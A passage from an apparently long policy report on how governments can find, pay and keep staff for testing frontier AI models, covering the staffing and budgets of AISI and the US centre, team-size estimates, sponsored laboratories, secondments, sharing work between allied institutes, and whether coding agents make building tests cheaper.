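A second government's results can also inform the public when the first publishes little. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra while the American centre was publishing little about American models. But AISI needed OpenAI to give it the models, and in September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make AISI wait until American officials had finished.

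## Where can a government find and keep the expertise?

An institute can notice biased or careless work only if some of its own staff know how to do that work well. AI developers want to hire the same people, and they pay far more.

### Staff, budgets and pay

AISI seems to be the largest of the government testers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100 in May, though AISI counts more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy, operations and strategy. The government has backed it with £360 million. If the US centre's $10 million is an eighth of AISI's annual budget, that budget is about £60 million. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, which would raise its annual budget by about two thirds if the money covers three years.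 The same package pays for an AI biosecurity laboratory and two cyber defence programmes, so other parts of government will soon be looking for some of the same specialists.

The think tank IFP estimated in May 2026 that the US centre had about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

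Congress has not settled how much more to give the federal AI security centre. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

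The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That figure included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so it is a poor guide to how many people there can test a model. The Office pays its staff on the EU's common civil service grades.

AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advert from August, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the civil service salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. AISI had to go outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists to offer this. The top of the ordinary US federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly equal to £145,000, so pay does not explain why AISI is so much bigger than the US centre.

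Neither salary is close to what developers offer. Many AISI staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". Someone who gives up $2 million a year for AISI's top salary takes a pay cut of about 90%. Conflict-of-interest rules add to the financial loss. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined AISI, and the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion.

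These sacrifices show that a government can recruit at least a hundred or so good people. It is harder to tell whether it can keep them, because none of the three bodies seems to publish a turnover rate. ABC News reported in November that the US centre had lost staff as well as leaders. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter article from early 2025, pointed out that virtually all of the centre's employees were still on probation when the White House suggested that agencies consider firing probationary staff. The centre survived, but people who can earn ten times as much elsewhere may leave before their jobs are threatened again.

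### Would a large country need hundreds of auditors?

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of staff on other industries. They took the number of people who do each kind of auditing for the US government and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of $25 billion in 2024.

| Audits in | Public staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
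| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The answer depends heavily on which industry AI resembles, and revenue is an odd basis for scaling. If AI revenue quadrupled, the aviation figure would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600 people, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits, and they call the estimate a rough first approximation.

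Their other estimate, that one threat could take up to a dozen auditors, is more useful because it is based on the work involved. At that rate, an institute testing four models at once for four threats would need up to 192 people, which is also in the hundreds.

### Why a buyer needs skills of its own

A government could save on salaries by buying more of its tests, but it would still need people who can use what it buys. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A chemist, for example, can learn much more from another laboratory's results than an accountant can.

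A firm's research produces discoveries and also makes the firm better at learning from other people's. Cohen and Levinthal found that American manufacturers' research spending fitted this idea, since it responded to how hard the relevant outside knowledge was to learn. They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may become unable to recognise what it has missed. They thought that one expert who reads everything and tells the others is not enough in such a field, because nobody can predict which outside knowledge will matter.

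The evidence came from companies, and research spending is only a rough measure of the ability to learn. But the argument fits AI testing well, since someone who has never run a cyber range would struggle to judge a contractor's report on one.

An intelligent customer has to be able to do several things with a test that it buys, such as a cyber range:

- **Specify it.** Staff turn a worry about attackers into requirements that a supplier can meet, and decide before signing how they will judge the result.
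- **Rerun it.** They run the range on their own machines with a model whose abilities they already know, and with more than one spending limit. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).
- **Find its faults.** Somebody has to read the logs. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed its way to an answer, or failed because the question was flawed.
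- **Reject it.** The contract has to allow this, and the institute needs another test to use in the meantime. A manager also has to be willing to explain the delay to ministers.

An institute can test whether its staff would find faults in a supplier's tool. An engineer could secretly introduce five faults into a working cyber range, such as a grader that misses partial success or a machine that the attacker can't reach, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only two, they would probably miss most of a supplier's mistakes.

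### The smallest useful team

Nobody seems to have published a minimum size for such a team, so the estimate below rests on assumptions. It covers one risk area, cyber attacks, for an institute that buys its main tests. It assumes each person works 200 days a year after leave, training and illness.

| Work in a year | Assumption | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model and specifications | Two new ranges, 60 days each | 120 |
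| Checking deliveries | Two ranges, 80 days each | 160 |
| Testing models | 12 models, 30 days each | 360 |
| Looking after the framework, sandboxes and logs | One person | 200 |
| Building small tests and trying out elicitation methods | One person | 200 |
| Briefing officials and other institutes | Two days a week | 100 |
| Total | | 1,140 |

That comes to 5.7 people, which rounds up to six. If three leading companies each released a model every two months, the team would test 12 of the 18 models released each year. Thirty days of staff time is enough for three people to work for two weeks, the longest that AISI's automated tests took in its pilot scheme.

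A team of six also allows two people for each essential skill: attacking networks, getting the most out of models, and running the platform. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, and the institute replaces nobody that year. With one person for each skill, the chance of losing at least one skill completely is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With two people for each skill, the chance falls to 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%.

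The team also needs someone to handle contracts, security and recruitment, which brings it to seven people. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, in line with AISI and METR. At an AISI salary of £110,000, multiplied by the 1.8 that IFP uses to cover overheads, each person would cost about £200,000 a year and the team £1.4 million. Two ranges at £1 million each would add £2 million. About 40% of the total would therefore go on people who mostly don't build the main tests.

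A finance ministry may object to that, and the numbers are worse at American costs. Four such teams, for cyber, chemistry, biology and loss of control, would have 28 people and cost $9.8 million, almost exactly what the US centre gets from Congress. Sharing the platform engineers and the support post would cut this to about 19 people and $6.7 million, but would leave only about $3 million for tests and computing.

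The weakest assumption is that each model needs 30 person-days. If proper elicitation took a dozen people a month, as the upper figure from Stein and colleagues might suggest, testing 12 models would take 2,880 person-days, and the cyber team would need 18 specialists instead of six. A team of six could still check a supplier's range, but it would have to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly.

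IFP estimates that the US centre needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI plan. Even the larger figure may be too low for testing. IFP assumes that tests can run "for many years" before they need major updates, so the centre could hire engineers early and then move them to other work, but AISI's ranges have not lasted nearly that long.

### Sponsored laboratories

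A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) lets the US government use experts who aren't on civil service pay scales. The center's staff work for a university or non-profit, which can pay more than the civil service, but the center works almost entirely for the government. A federal agency sponsors it under an agreement that normally lasts up to five years. Renewals are common, though the agency must first review whether it still needs the center. MIT, for example, has run Lincoln Laboratory since 1951.

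Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts, and they need their sponsor's approval to work for other agencies. In return, the government lets them see secret information and confidential company data that it would not show an ordinary contractor. This arrangement is attractive for AI testing because a specialist can work on the same problem for ten years and the center does not need OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer.

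The faults of FFRDCs come from the same long relationship. The sponsor seldom invites anyone else to bid, so it has little idea what the work should cost. Sponsors also find it easier to give an extra job to a laboratory that already has a contract than to run a competition, and private firms have long complained that FFRDCs take work the firms could do. Congress has responded by limiting how many staff-years the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs. A sponsor can also come to rely on a non-profit laboratory's judgement instead of its own, just as it can with Boeing's. The Pentagon's test office lost access to its own data for about two months because an FFRDC operator held the repository.

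In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists named four laboratories that could act as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409, assessing the standards that the NSA uses to decide which models are dangerous. The four are a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a communications and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The federation acknowledges that this would take extra time and money, but considers that manageable because the laboratories already have defence contracts and technical staff.

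The aim is to give the NSA an outside check, but the NSA sponsors the IDA centre, and its parent, the Defense Department, sponsors the other three. The laboratories therefore have a reason to please the agency whose work they would be checking, though they have none to please a developer. A sponsor outside the Defense Department would be better. NIST, the US centre's parent, already has experience as a sponsor, having sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC run by MITRE since 2014.

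The laboratories would also have to show that they can elicit a frontier model's abilities. Experience with military AI and cybersecurity projects is relevant, but METR or Irregular probably has more practice at elicitation. An agency could check this by asking a laboratory and an experienced evaluator to test the same public model, then comparing the results.

### Secondments

A secondment lets an institute borrow someone whose employer keeps the job open. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to borrow staff this way from universities, state governments and some non-profits, usually for up to two years at first. Other federal agencies can also lend staff, sometimes without charge. IFP treats both methods as stopgaps that could not support even its $26 million version of the centre. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest researcher arrangements.

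The main weakness of short stays is the time lost to learning. If a new arrival needs six months to learn an institute's tests and tools and everyone stays two years, a quarter of the team is learning at any time, on average, and a team of six replaces three people every year. If everyone stays four years, the share falls to an eighth. Learning may take longer in practice, and hiring adds its own delay. AISI requires a security clearance, which normally means five years' residence in the UK, and its job advert lists six stages of selection before vetting.

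Secondments are better for bringing in specialist knowledge than for providing continuity. A biologist seconded from a defence laboratory can write the risk model in a year and then return, while permanent staff keep the logs and remember why the institute rejected the last supplier. An institute that fills its platform team with secondees may be unable to rerun old tests once they leave.

Staff on loan from an AI developer would know most about the newest models, but they would see private tests and then return to the company that wants to pass them. The American law avoids this because it does not cover loans from commercial firms. It does not address people who leave for a developer after a "tour of duty", though, and an evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has some reason not to embarrass it now. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods would help, but people who had already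 taken a large pay cut to join the institute would have to wait longer for their next pay rise.

### Dividing the work between allies

Institutes can also borrow each other's expertise. AISI spent thousands of hours building the test suites that it used on 16 models in its first year. If the total was 5,000 hours, the work averaged more than 300 hours per model, and sharing the suites with an ally could spread those hours over more models. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to make their work interoperable, and they ran several joint tests in the following months.

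They could go further and specialise. Suppose two institutes each want a seven-person team for cyber and another for biology, 28 people in all. If one took cyber and the other biology, they would need only 14, but neither could judge the other's results. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that each should keep a couple of people in the ally's subject to rerun a sample of its tests and read the logs. That would take 18 people, still saving ten salaries.

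Dividing testing between countries is risky because governments fall out or want different things. After the White House asked developers to make the UK's AISI wait for access to new models, a British government would be unwise to leave all its biology testing to the United States. Secrecy also limits sharing, because two close intelligence partners can share a risk model that names real threat actors, but most members of the international network could not see it.

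Smaller countries have less choice. A country that can afford only four specialists cannot cover even one area properly, but it could lend two of them to AISI for a year. They would return with experience of testing frontier models, which would be hard to buy.

### Do coding agents make building cheaper?

AI agents now write a lot of software, so an institute might need fewer engineers. In early 2025 Hyperdimensional predicted that evaluations could become cheaper to develop as AI systems learned to build them, and this has partly happened. Language models generated the environments in which AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software suppliers, and AISI's August advert lists fluency with coding agents as an advantage, but Zero Energy still took five months.

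The best published account of the resources required, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, covers a related task. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform. They tried three methods. A coding agent read the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system through a test built in Inspect, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

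The agents found serious flaws that AISI had missed. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data for less than £150, a route the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. All the model use in the project cost less than £1,000. Staff time cost far more. Five people working the full two weeks at £1,000 a day each would have cost £50,000.

Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious problems, but it ended up taking the most staff time. Many of the problems were less serious than the model's reports indicated or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. AISI sometimes used a second model to filter the reports, but its engineers still had to check them, and only the most experienced could pick out the important ones.

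Agent-written tests probably have the same problem. Suppose an institute wants 100 small cyber tasks, and an engineer needs four hours to write each one, or 400 hours in total. An agent drafts all of them overnight. An expert then spends an hour and a half checking each task, and a third of the tasks need another two hours of repair. The total is about 217 hours, 46% less than writing them by hand. If checking took more than about three hours and 20 minutes per task, writing them by hand would be quicker.

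The value of the saving also depends on whose time the work takes. A junior engineer or a contractor can write many of the tasks, but checking them requires the two or three people who know what a real attack looks like. An institute could save 183 hours overall and still finish later because the checking had to wait for those people, who were already busy testing models.

Some checks are easy to automate. The institute can require a solver for every task, as DSIT did with its range suppliers, and discard any task that its solver can't complete. But this check won't detect shortcuts that let a model pass a task, and the agent that wrote the task may overlook them for the same reason it left them there.

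Coding agents also raise the problem behind DSIT's ban on logging. The strongest ones belong to the companies whose models the institute wants to test. If the institute uses them to write secret tests, it needs the developer to promise to keep no logs. Otherwise it has to use a weaker open-weight model.

Cheaper coding does not always favour making over buying, because contractors can use the same coding agents and lower their prices. The institute benefits most on work it would otherwise pay a supplier to do only because the supplier knows the code, such as converting old tests to a new framework or repairing a range after the contract ends. An agent can read a departed contractor's code in minutes, and the institute then needs one engineer who can tell whether the repair works.
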